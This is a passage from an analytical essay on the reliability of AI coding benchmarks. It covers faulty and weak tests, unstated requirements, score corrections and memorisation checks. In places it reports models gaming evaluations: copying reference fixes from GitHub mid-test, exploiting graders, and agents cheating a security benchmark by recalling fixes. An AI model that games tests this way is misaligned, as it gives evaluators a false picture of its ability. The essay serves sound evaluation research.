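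Dropping tasks explains at most 9 points of Sol's 31-point gain. On the old version, Sol solved 472 of 731 tasks, or 64.6%. If it had failed all 89 of the tasks that Dan and colleagues later dropped, its score on the remaining 642 would have been 472/642, or 73.5%. The effect is probably smaller, since 33 of the 89 had weak tests that would have been easy to pass. At least 22 points must come from repaired tasks, better grading software or differences in how the model was run.

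Another change in V2, blocking internet access during attempts, lowers scores. Dan and colleagues made this change after finding that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. If the older scores include some successes that depended on copying, the repairs raised scores by more than the net gain.

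In one task, from a project called flipt, scores rose because the new grading software stopped failing correct patches. Every correct patch has to update a configuration file that the tests also use. The old software then tried to apply the tests' own changes to the same file, ran into a conflict and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this caused a total of 44 failed runs for Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the old version. The new software restores the file before it adds the tests, and neither model fails any runs this way.

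Another task, from the security scanner vuls, asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner cannot read an application's name and its folder is called Sample.app, the tests expect the name "Sample". The old instruction was to keep names exactly as they are, so models answered "Sample.app", and no system solved the task. The new instruction is to remove the ending, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues ran on it now succeed. They checked 27 repaired instructions this way. Every system had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. They probably didn't fail those 15 earlier because they lacked the ability.

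However, rewriting an instruction both removes an unfair demand and gives the model new information. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in less widely used programming languages, offers a way to separate these two effects. It repaired the tests of 63 tasks without changing the descriptions, so it could grade the same patches before and after the repair.

Correcting a task's tests can raise or lower a score. In one of these tasks, a function had to accept text in an additional format. All three of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts added the new format and kept support for the old one. They failed the original tests because of a check on the old format, but they pass the repaired tests. In another task, the original tests didn't check behaviour that the description explicitly requires. The repaired tests do, and a solution that used to pass now fails.

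### What the repaired score leaves open

V2 measures programming ability better than the version it replaced, but three things limit what a score of 99.4% means.

Dan and colleagues dropped 12% of the original tasks, and the selection was not random. For example, they dropped tasks whose tests depended on how the reference solution was written, because they could not state the requirement without giving the solution away. The remaining tasks have requirements that someone could put into words, so they may differ from the dropped tasks in other ways too.

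The instructions have also become more complete. Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements add a short statement of something the tests already enforced, such as an exact value, the order of results or the arguments of a function. A model working on V2 therefore rarely has to guess such details. Users' two-line requests leave a great deal unsaid, so a 99% success rate on V2 does not mean that a model will satisfy those requests 99% of the time.

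Memorisation is the limitation that the repair addressed least. The tasks' codebases and fixes were public before developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues stop a model from looking up a fix during the test, but they acknowledge that this does nothing about fixes the model remembers. However, the same fixes were public before the repair, so memorisation can explain little of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31-point gain unless the repair somehow made the fixes easier to recall.

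### Writing the instruction and the tests for each other

If mismatches between instructions and tests come from reusing old pull requests, benchmark builders should be able to avoid most of them by writing both from scratch. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark made this way. In each of its 186 tasks, the model gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has to build a complete program or library.

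A software engineer, working with a language model, writes the hidden tests first and then a specification that covers everything they check. The tests use only the parts of the software that a user would see, so the model being tested can organise its code as it likes. A task has a median of 38 tests and the model must pass every one, so even rare faults would be very damaging. If each test had an independent 1% chance of being faulty, about 32% of tasks with 38 tests would contain at least one faulty test (1 − 0.99³⁸). To prevent this, AI reviewers checked each task over several rounds. They compared the tests with the specification, then studied the failures of real attempts, and another agent corrected the faults they found.

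Ding and colleagues then measured how often faulty tasks still caused failures. They took one full run of the benchmark from each of four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3), 744 attempts in total. A language model classified each failed test as the fault of either the tested model or the task, using the specification, the test, the error message and the generated code. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failed test to the task. In 13 of these, the tested model had also made mistakes, so it would have failed anyway. The other 16 attempts (2.2% of the total) would have counted as successes without the faulty tests.

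Those percentages are shares of all attempts, including the successful ones. Judging by the four models' average pass rates, roughly 380 of the 744 attempts failed, so faulty tasks caused closer to 4% of the failures. That is still very low compared with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

The judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the four models being tested and the highest scorer on the benchmark, at 67.7%. A model that misread a specification when attempting a task may well misread it the same way when judging. It would then tend to classify its own failures as faulty tasks and other models' failures as model errors. Ding and colleagues also warn that a requirement can follow from several passages of a long specification taken together. A judge that overlooks one of those passages would classify a real model error as a faulty task, and the 3.9% figure would be too high.

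The figure may also be too low, because Ding and colleagues had used the same kind of audit to find and repair faults while building the benchmark. Most of the faults that an AI reviewer recognises were therefore gone before the final count, and any others could have been missed both times. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found a quarter more faulty tasks than the agents did. Engineers could check whether the same is true of E2E-SWE by reviewing a few dozen failed attempts.

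An older benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, provides some indirect support for Ding and colleagues' approach. Its tasks also involve building a codebase from a specification, but it grades the results with the original project's tests. Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models on both benchmarks with the same harness. All but two scored close to 10% on NL2Repo-Bench, while scores on E2E-SWE ranged from 11.7% to 67.7%. Tests that check details missing from the specification would produce this pattern, since good and mediocre models alike would fail them. But the two benchmarks use different projects, so some of the difference may be because NL2Repo-Bench's tasks are harder.

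The judge would have to be wrong very often for faulty tasks to matter as much on E2E-SWE as they did on SWE-Bench Pro. If it missed two of every three attempts that failed only because of the task, there would be 48 such attempts instead of 16, and correcting for them would raise the four models' average score by about 6.5 points.

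## When an unstated requirement is a flaw and when it is part of the test

When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they rewrote 119 instructions to mention requirements that the tests already checked. Cognition would have left some of those requirements out on purpose, because FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a model can work them out unaided. This disagreement affects how to read a score near half. Suppose a third of Claude Fable 5.2's zeros on FrontierCode 2.0 came only from requirements that the instructions leave out. Someone who thinks those requirements are unfair would put the model's score at up to 66% instead of 49.1%.

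### The case for stating whatever the tests check

Dan and colleagues gave their engineers a rule that the instruction must state every new behaviour that a hidden test checks. The advantage of this rule is that a failed test means the program does not do what the model was asked for.

The rule applies even to behaviour that a good engineer would have guessed. Only 25 of the 119 additions came from a flag that the engineers had confirmed. The other 94 came from the final review of the whole set, where a reviewer could add a missing detail without first showing that the tests had rejected a sensible solution. Some of these additions may have stated details that a model could fairly be expected to infer.

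In February 2026, OpenAI counted a task as faulty if its tests checked functionality that the description did not specify. By July, it counted an omission as a fault only if the missing requirement was "not reasonably inferable". It therefore let its investigating agents explore each task's codebase, because nearby code and the project's conventions often settle what an ambiguous instruction means. Human engineers judged more tasks faulty than the agents did, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the agents were cautious. But the engineers started from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, and a requirement may look more arbitrary to someone who hasn't explored the code around it.

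### The case for leaving things out

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that people still have to step in because models misread what a user wants or ignore unwritten constraints. Typical unwritten constraints are to reuse the project's existing code, follow its conventions and write tests that would catch a bug. A benchmark that spells all this out can't detect the problem, because models have become very good at following long, careful specifications.

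Cognition's example of such a specification comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a command line. The task is to write a faster replacement for the code that checks whether two networks have the same structure in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instruction lists features that the model need not build and specifies how to treat the values `1` and `True`, which Python considers equal. It also describes the hidden tests. One set compares the results with NetworkX's, and another checks that the new version is at least 5,000 times faster on random networks of 300 nodes.

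The passage Cognition quotes from this task asks the model to make the code 5,000 times faster but doesn't say how. Cognition's claim that the task fully specifies the approach is therefore an exaggeration, at least for that passage. A benchmark can also be hard when its instructions are complete. Even the best model on E2E-SWE, which gives full specifications, failed about a third of the tasks. Cognition's narrower point, that such tasks don't measure whether a model notices what the user forgot to say, is better supported.

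FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Lu and colleagues add the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and say this gives the model the same context as a human contributor. But a model in an automated run can't ask the maintainer when it is unsure, as a human contributor could, so it has to guess.

### Thoroughness criteria

Cognition calls one group of grading criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 "thoroughness". These criteria check for correct behaviour that the instruction does not mention but that a model can be expected to infer from it and the existing code. They are meant to catch solutions that do what the user literally asked but leave a serious fault.

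One example is a bug that occurs in two related parts of a program, but the user reports it in only one of them. A thorough solution fixes both. Suppose a program can import contacts from two file formats, and a user complains that one importer crashes when a phone number is missing. If the other importer contains the same mistake, a model that repairs only the first has done what it was told, but the user will have to come back about the other.

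Dan and colleagues' rule would require the instruction to mention the second importer. Cognition would leave it out, since a look at the neighbouring code reveals the problem and no user would want only half of the problem fixed.

Brand and Denain counted the SWE-bench Verified task about negative hours as faulty because its tests also check negative minutes. Under Cognition's definition, the minutes check is closer to a reasonable thoroughness criterion, because anyone who fixes the handling of negative hours has good reason to check negative minutes too.

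Some tests that go beyond the instruction are still flawed under the definition. The tests for sympy-18199, the task about a missing root, cover a larger change than the instruction describes. According to the developers' summary, which OpenAI reproduces, the function now supports composite (non-prime) moduli. A model couldn't learn from the surrounding code that it was supposed to add this feature.

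### Three requirements, judged by each side

The table applies each side's published rules to three tasks from earlier sections. Of these, OpenAI has publicly ruled only on pylint, Dan and colleagues only on vuls, and Cognition only on jsonschema, so the other verdicts are inferences.

| What the instruction leaves out | OpenAI | Dan and colleagues | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| pylint: a new helper function must be called `get_annotation` | Flaw | Flaw: state the name | Flaw |
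| vuls: an application in the folder Sample.app must be listed as "Sample" | Flaw | Flaw: state the behaviour | Probably a flaw |
| jsonschema: every line of a long warning must go through the new function | Probably a flaw | Flaw: drop the task | Fair |

The pylint task is the easy one to classify as flawed, because its tests require a function name that does not exist in the codebase before the fix. OpenAI grants that a model might happen to choose that name. Lu and colleagues agree in principle that the task is unfair, since they give tests that look for exact function names as an example of unfair grading.

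One solution is to give the model the names that the tests use. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases from scratch, each task has an "interface contract" that specifies the names, arguments, return values and error types the tests rely on, but leaves the architecture and algorithms to the model.

The vuls task is less obvious. Macs normally hide the ".app" ending, so an engineer who uses a Mac might well think of removing it. But the old instruction did not say what to do when the scanner could not read an application's name, and its closest rule, to keep names exactly as they are, suggested keeping the ending. A model that tried hard to respect the user's wishes would have been more likely to fail.

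Cognition's answer would depend on whether vuls already removed such endings elsewhere in its code. If it did, Cognition could call the requirement inferable, though the instruction would still be misleading. Dan and colleagues mention no such precedent, and one would make no difference under their rule.

The real disagreement is over the jsonschema task. The instruction is to use the new `LOG_WARNING` function, which adds the prefix "warning:", for every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of each long message. This violated a requirement that the maintainer treated as blocking, although the user sees the same text.

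Dan and colleagues could not fix this by stating the requirement in the instruction, because their own rule bars instructions from prescribing how code is written. They also dropped tasks whose tests check how code is written. In February, OpenAI wrote that ideal tests ignore "specific unimportant implementation details". That standard would also exclude the blocker if the detail is unimportant, but the maintainer thinks it is important.

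There is a good argument that the instruction already contains the requirement. A four-line warning is still one message, and the purpose of such a function is to control where warnings go from a single place. But someone could read the instruction as a request to replace every piece of code that prints the prefix "warning:", which is what Opus 4.8 did. Even if the first reading is better, that doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. FrontierCode has non-blocking criteria for style and readability, and under one of those Opus 4.8 would have lost a few points instead of all of them.

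### Whether a newcomer could find it

The two sides agree more than their rules suggest. Lu and colleagues call a test unfair if it checks behaviour found in neither the instruction nor the codebase, which is close to OpenAI's standard from July. Under either standard, a reader can ask of any disputed task whether a competent engineer new to the project could find the requirement in the code or its conventions.

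The guidelines for ExpertCrowd-SWE build on the same idea. Vrdoljak and colleagues told their engineers that difficulty must come from reasoning and never from withheld information. They accept four sources of difficulty:

- The solution has to bring together several parts of the codebase.
- There is a real trade-off, for example if making the code faster endangers something that the task says must be kept.
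- The project has conventions that nobody wrote down but that a newcomer can discover.
- The work comes in stages, and an early decision affects the later ones.

They also rule out four:

- The solution depends on facts that appear nowhere in the codebase.
- Only one implementation is acceptable, and the instruction gives no sign of it.
- A single file gives away the whole answer.
- The model can read the grader or the reference solution.

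The name `get_annotation` falls under the first of the excluded sources. Whether the jsonschema blocker falls under the second depends on whether "every warning message" counts as a sign. ExpertCrowd-SWE mostly avoids this question by checking what a program does through its public interface, so it can penalise a model for breaking a hidden convention only if that affects the program's behaviour. As a result, the benchmark largely misses faults like the one in Opus 4.8's code, which would cause trouble only later.

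Many conventions are easy to find. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which projects leave instructions for AI agents. Of the projects that have such instructions, 74.4% include at least one rule about code conventions. But no list covers everything. The guidelines supplied with the jsonschema task, for example, cover formatting, tests and where to start a new branch, but not long warnings.

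When a benchmark tests for a convention that nobody wrote down, its builder could be asked for evidence that the convention exists. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a tool that gathers similar evidence to brief an agent before it starts work. RepoNorm collects the norms that a project states and proposes others from patterns in its code. For each norm, it records which files are covered, when the norm applies and what the exceptions are, then checks the norm against the code. A benchmark builder could justify an unstated criterion in the same way, for example by showing that nine of a project's ten importers already handle missing fields.

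The most direct check is for the builder to give the instruction and the codebase to several engineers who have never worked on the project, and count how many meet the requirement. Lu and colleagues report a limited version of this check, in which Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the tasks to see whether the instructions were clear and the grading fair. They don't report how often the researchers passed.

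Model results are a poor way to decide whether an unstated requirement is a flaw or part of the test. Vrdoljak and colleagues required a check of any task on which Claude Opus 5 scored zero in all five trial runs, because a broken grader produces the same result as a very hard task. But a low pass rate doesn't show whether a requirement is impossible to infer or models are just bad at inferring it. No system passed the vuls task before its repair, and Opus 4.8 consistently failed the jsonschema task.

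A rise in scores after a repair, as on the vuls task, also doesn't help much in deciding whether the missing requirement was a flaw or part of the test. The models would probably have succeeded after the repair even if the requirement had been fair to infer, because the new instruction stated it.

### Whether maintainers agree with one another

FrontierCode's blockers are supposed to represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge, so it matters whether other maintainers of the same project would refuse the same things. There is very little evidence on this. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric design is inherently subjective and describe several rounds of review, but they give no figure for agreement between maintainers.

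One of their checks is for rubrics that are too rigid. The task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if the rubric rejects it, the rubric needs work. This should catch accidental strictness but is unlikely to catch a maintainer's personal taste, because the same person wrote the criteria and decides what counts as valid.

The nearest measurement is indirect, and it found little agreement. *VeeReview* (2026) had human raters judge 25 pull requests on how well the checks of the work matched the work itself. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.154, below the minimum of 0.61 set in advance, and no pair of raters scored above 0.184. The raters also disagreed on how pull requests by AI agents compared with those by humans.

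They were applying a research scheme to a small sample, not deciding what to merge into a project they know well. Maintainers of one project share its history and habits, so they may agree far more often. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge review some of ExpertCrowd-SWE's grades and to publish how often the judge disagrees, but that would not compare one maintainer with another.

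Cognition could make that comparison by having a second maintainer of each project grade the same solutions without seeing the first maintainer's criteria. If the two usually rejected the same changes, a blocker like the one in the jsonschema task would be much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

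## Checking that passing solutions are correct

Weak tests have the opposite effect from over-strict ones and make a score too high. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, the task django-16527, which concerns a "Save as new" button in Django, a Python framework for websites. The button makes a copy of a record, but Django showed it only to people with permission to change records. The fix requested in the issue was to check for permission to add records instead. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that checks for both permissions, so people who may add records but not change them still don't see the button. The patch passed because the hidden tests don't cover this combination.

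Such gaps arise because developers write tests to check their own fix and have little reason to test for mistakes they didn't make. The benchmark then applies those tests to patches from many systems, which make other mistakes.

### Early audits of accepted patches

To find false passes, an auditor has to look for cases where the solutions a benchmark accepted fail. In 2023, the EvalPlus project did this for HumanEval by adding many more tests. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the pass rates of 26 models fell by as much as 29% in relative terms, and their ranking changed.

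In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked the accepted SWE-bench patches of one agent based on GPT-4. They judged 12.5% of its accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified wrong and another 9.8% incomplete.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, an older subset of 300 tasks. In one task, a plotting library must fit a curve to data with missing values, and the original test has gaps in both the *x* and the *y* values. An agent from IBM removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. Its code passed, but it fails when only *x* has a gap. Across the two benchmarks, *UTBoost* found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. It found nearly half of the wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified without new tests,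 because the software that reads the test logs had missed some of the benchmark's own tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. They first ran each project's whole test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it can accept a patch that breaks something tested in another file. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passes. One of these patches encoded users' session data in a format that Django's existing decoder could not read. These failures are strong evidence that the patches are wrong, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, and Wang and colleagues excluded tests that check only formatting or give unstable results.

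They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the reference solution behave differently. It succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the correct behavior. Counting only the clear cases, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

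### How SWE-ABS strengthens a task's tests

SWE-ABS, which Yu, Cao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, probes the tests more systematically. It has two stages, and GPT-5 does most of the writing in both.

The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then reviews them for details that only the reference solution would have. For instance, it changes a test that requires an exact error message to check for the essential words instead. Next, a program identifies the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. The program runs the tests and records which of these lines they miss. GPT-5 then writes tests for those lines.

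A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so the second stage produces plausible but wrong patches, called mutants, to see whether the tests reject them. In one task, astropy-14365, a program reads data files in which "NO" stands for a missing value, and the requested fix is to ignore case. The reference solution accepts any capitalization. GPT-5 wrote a mutant that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the tests contained only the first two spellings, so adding a test with "No" would catch it.

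Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is really wrong. On a sample of 100 mutants, their verdicts on correctness matched human verdicts 98% of the time. If a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If a mutant turns out to be correct but fails, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

The first batch of extra tests lowers scores by 10.3 points on average. The search for untested lines brings the drop to 11.3 points, and the mutants bring it to 14.6. So about 70% of the drop comes from the first batch, which a capable model wrote with access to the reference solution. UTBoost used an older model and did not show it the reference solution, which may be why its tests reject only 1% of the same patches.

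### Scores under the stronger tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, all from the top 30 systems on its leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) fail the stronger tests. Scores fall by 14.56 percentage points on average, from about 74% to 59%. For 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests fails the stronger ones.

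All 30 systems change position. TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model drops from first (78.8%) to fifth (62.2%), and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moves from second to first. The original scores of the 30 systems were within 8.4 points of one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them. UTBoost's tests lower the same scores by only 0.7 points on average and still move 24 systems. In a separate comparison of 29 models that used only a command line, scores ranged from 8% to 74%, no model moved more than three places, and 17 did not move.

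However, the share of false passes differs between systems. Among the top 30, scores dropped by 14% to 26% of their original value. Two of these systems used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but 14% of the accepted patches from Sonar's agent failed the stronger tests, compared with 23% from the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Subtracting the same number of points from every leaderboard score would hide these differences.

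Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and applied them to patches from 13 agents. Success rates fell by an average of 16.46 points, and on 97 of the tasks, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. But the 150 tasks came only from those that some agent had passed. Stricter tests can't lower scores on tasks that no agent passed, so the drop on the whole benchmark would be smaller. The best agent passed 45.9% of all tasks, so some agent passed at least that share, which puts the drop on the whole benchmark between about 7.6 and 16.5 points.

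### Whether the new tests reject correct patches

GPT-5 sees the reference solution while it writes tests, so the tests may require behavior that only the reference solution has. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found this problem in 53 tasks. In one of them, pytest-7205, a program crashed when it displayed certain values. The reference solution fixes the crash but happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer. The researchers revised or removed such tests before calculating the 19.8%. They report no similar inspection for SWE-Bench Pro.

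They call the 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The second figure is unknown, but there are signs that it isn't zero. Even after the repair, the 53 tasks account for 23% of all rejections, although they make up only 11% of the benchmark. These tasks may have had weaker tests to begin with, but the same pattern would appear if the repaired tests were still too strict. Without these tasks, there are 1,683 rejections (15.2% of accepted patches) and the average drop is 11.2 points.

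The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. They counted 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but they had no category for correct patches.

Some rejections are debatable. In django-10973, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, and the reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. A careful engineer might foresee that, but Dan and colleagues would want an unstated requirement like this in the instruction.

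Language models often make mistakes when writing tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked generated tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. The best configuration's tests reproduced the original bug on 59.3% of tasks, but on only 9.2% they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. This standard is strict, since each task had 133 patches on average, and it relies on the original benchmarks' verdicts about which patches are correct. The result is still a reason not to treat failing a generated test as proof that a patch is wrong.

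For SWE-bench Verified, then, the estimated share of false passes depends heavily on what counts as wrong:

| What counts as a wrong patch | Share of accepted patches | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fails UTBoost's tests (top 30 systems) | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| Fails any of the developers' own tests (three agents) | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| Certainly wrong, by testing and human review (three agents, estimate) | 11.0% | 6.4 |
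| Fails SWE-ABS's tests, without the 53 doubtful tasks (top 30) | 15.2% | 11.2 |
| Fails SWE-ABS's tests (top 30) | 19.8% | 14.6 |
| Behaves differently from the reference solution (three agents) | 29.6% | 17.3 |

"One in five" is a reasonable central figure, but 10% is also defensible. The true figure could also be higher, because even the strictest tests can miss mistakes. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) bases its method for comparing repair tools on the fact that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. A patch that passes SWE-ABS may still contain a mistake that nobody has tested for. For example, *Probe to Generate* (2026) strengthened tests in another way and lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, and its tests mostly rejected different patches from those UTBoost's tests rejected.

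Weak tests are also hard to spot by reading. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues judged insufficient tests to be the main fault in only 34 of the 731 tasks. In one of these, the tests for a new cache cover only what happens after an error, so a cache that never stores anything would pass. SWE-ABS rejected previously accepted patches on nearly two-thirds of the tasks it tried. Some of those rejections will be mistaken, but the difference between the two results is too large for mistakes alone to explain. Since the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro wrote almost no new tests, the 99.4% score on the repaired version probably includes wrong solutions too.

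### Correct solutions that the model did not work out

Some solutions pass because the model looked up the published fix or exploited the grader. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes safeguards against such passes and warns that the safeguards may be incomplete.

Stronger tests don't catch a model that looks up the reference solution and copies it, because that solution is correct. Whether such a pass should count depends on what is being measured, since the program works but is no evidence that the model could have written it. Dan and colleagues found that a model had copied on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it passed. When they blocked the source, it still solved 237 of them, so at most 114 of the passes, about a third, depended on copying. The real number is probably lower, because a model that repeats 351 tasks it has solved will fail some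 of them by chance. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Chance can't explain most of that drop, because only 15 failures became passes.

### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

A short formula corrects a score for false passes and false failures together. Let *p* be the pass rate, *q* the share of passes that are wrong, and *b* the share of tasks that reject every correct solution. Call the remaining tasks sound. Out of *N* tasks, the model passes *pN*, and *p*(1 − *q*)*N* of its passes are correct. All of these must be on the (1 − *b*)*N* sound tasks, because the others accept no correct solution. The success rate on sound tasks is therefore

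*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *b*).

If a model passes 490 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks (49%) and 20% of those passes are wrong, 392 correct solutions remain. If 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution, the model could have succeeded on only 700.

| Wrong passes (*q*) | Tasks that reject every correct solution (*b*) | Success rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 392/1,000 = 39% |
| 0% | 30% | 490/700 = 70% |
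| 20% | 30% | 392/700 = 56% |

So the same 49% can mean anything from 39% to 70%. When *q* and *b* are equal, the two errors cancel and the published score is right.

The formula assumes that a task's tests either accept correct solutions or reject all of them. Most audits count faulty tasks more broadly. For instance, OpenAI's 30% for SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks that models pass. Putting *b* = 30% and *q* = 0 into the formula for the best model, which scores 80.3%, gives an impossible 115%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The lower figure gives 94%, but the higher one still gives more than 100%. Either some of the passes are wrong or some of the "unsolvable" tasks can be solved, perhaps by a model that reproduces the required names from its training data.

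*q* also depends on which systems were audited. Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. If a model gets half of its solutions right, 5 of every 55 passes are wrong, or 9%. If it gets a tenth right, 9 of every 19 passes are wrong, or 47%. A weaker model can therefore have a much higher *q* on the same tests. In the SWE-ABS results, 34% of GPT-5 nano's accepted patches failed the stronger tests, compared with 22% of Claude 4.5 Opus's.

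Most importantly, *q* and *b* must come from a single audit of one benchmark, with the same definition of a correct solution for both. In the example, the 20% resembles a finding about SWE-bench Verified and the 30% resembles a finding about SWE-Bench Pro, so the resulting 56% describes neither benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified does have audits of both errors. TRAE's top score of 78.8% fell to 62.2% under SWE-ABS's tests. The value of *b* is probably below the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI found faulty. If so, the corrected score is between 62% and 62.2/0.836 = 74%. However, the two audits used different standards. SWE-ABS's tests can reject a patch for lacking behaviour that the task description doesn't mention, whereas OpenAI treated such omissions as the task's fault. Combining the two results may therefore penalise a model for missing an unstated requirement in one part of the calculation and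 excuse it for the same thing in the other.

Nobody can yet make this correction for Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. The formula needs a pass rate, and that figure is a rubric score. Epoch AI notes that Cognition reported the pass rate separately for version 1.1. Lu and colleagues come closest to giving a value for *q*, stating that FrontierCode's first version had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. That is encouraging, but they give neither rate, and a false positive rate usually means the share of wrong solutions that pass, not the share of passes that are wrong.

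## Checking whether models have seen the answers

Cutting off internet access during a run stops a model from looking up a published fix, but the model may still remember it from training. SWE-bench's tasks come from popular projects whose code, release notes and discussions are probably in most models' training data. Researchers have to establish separately whether a model has seen a task and how much that raised its score.

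### Asking a model for the fix

The best evidence that a model has seen a task is that it can supply details it wasn't given. In February 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such recall on every task in SWE-bench Verified. It gave an older model, GPT-5, each task's description, tests and reference solution. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the tested model to produce them, and could adapt its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained. Where recall looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

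The three examples that OpenAI published are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash got only the name of a task, django-11099. It reproduced details of the description and both changed lines of the fix, which stops Django from accepting usernames that end in a line break.
- GPT-5.2 got a task's name and part of its title, about a login function that queries the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition that the fix adds, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. But it put the condition too early in the function, where it would turn away some valid logins.
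- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the code below it. The fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and Opus could have learned them from any old copy of the library.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks and solutions, but it didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for a different group of models. Human experts gave a model a task's name and a few pieces of the issue, revealed more pieces round by round, and looked for correct details they hadn't supplied. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified. That figure includes cases where a model identified only the file or function the fix changed, which someone familiar with the project might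 guess. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled the content of the fix or its tests, which is much harder to guess.

Newer models also recall fixes. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reports that recalling fixes was one of two ways agents cheated on a security benchmark. The systems tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A model that recalls nothing under questioning may still have seen the task. Comparing a model's solutions with the published ones doesn't help much either. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, found that passing solutions were not near-copies of the reference solutions, but acknowledged that this doesn't rule out contamination. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that a model can remember how a fix works and write it differently, and that it can also write the same code as the developers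 without having seen it, because the issue leaves little choice.

### Questions that should be unanswerable

Another approach is to give a model too little information to do a job and see whether it succeeds anyway. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, showed Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. The models saw no code and no list of files. For comparison, the researchers used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection that covers other popular projects, and two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new GitHub issues. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

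| Source of the issues | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

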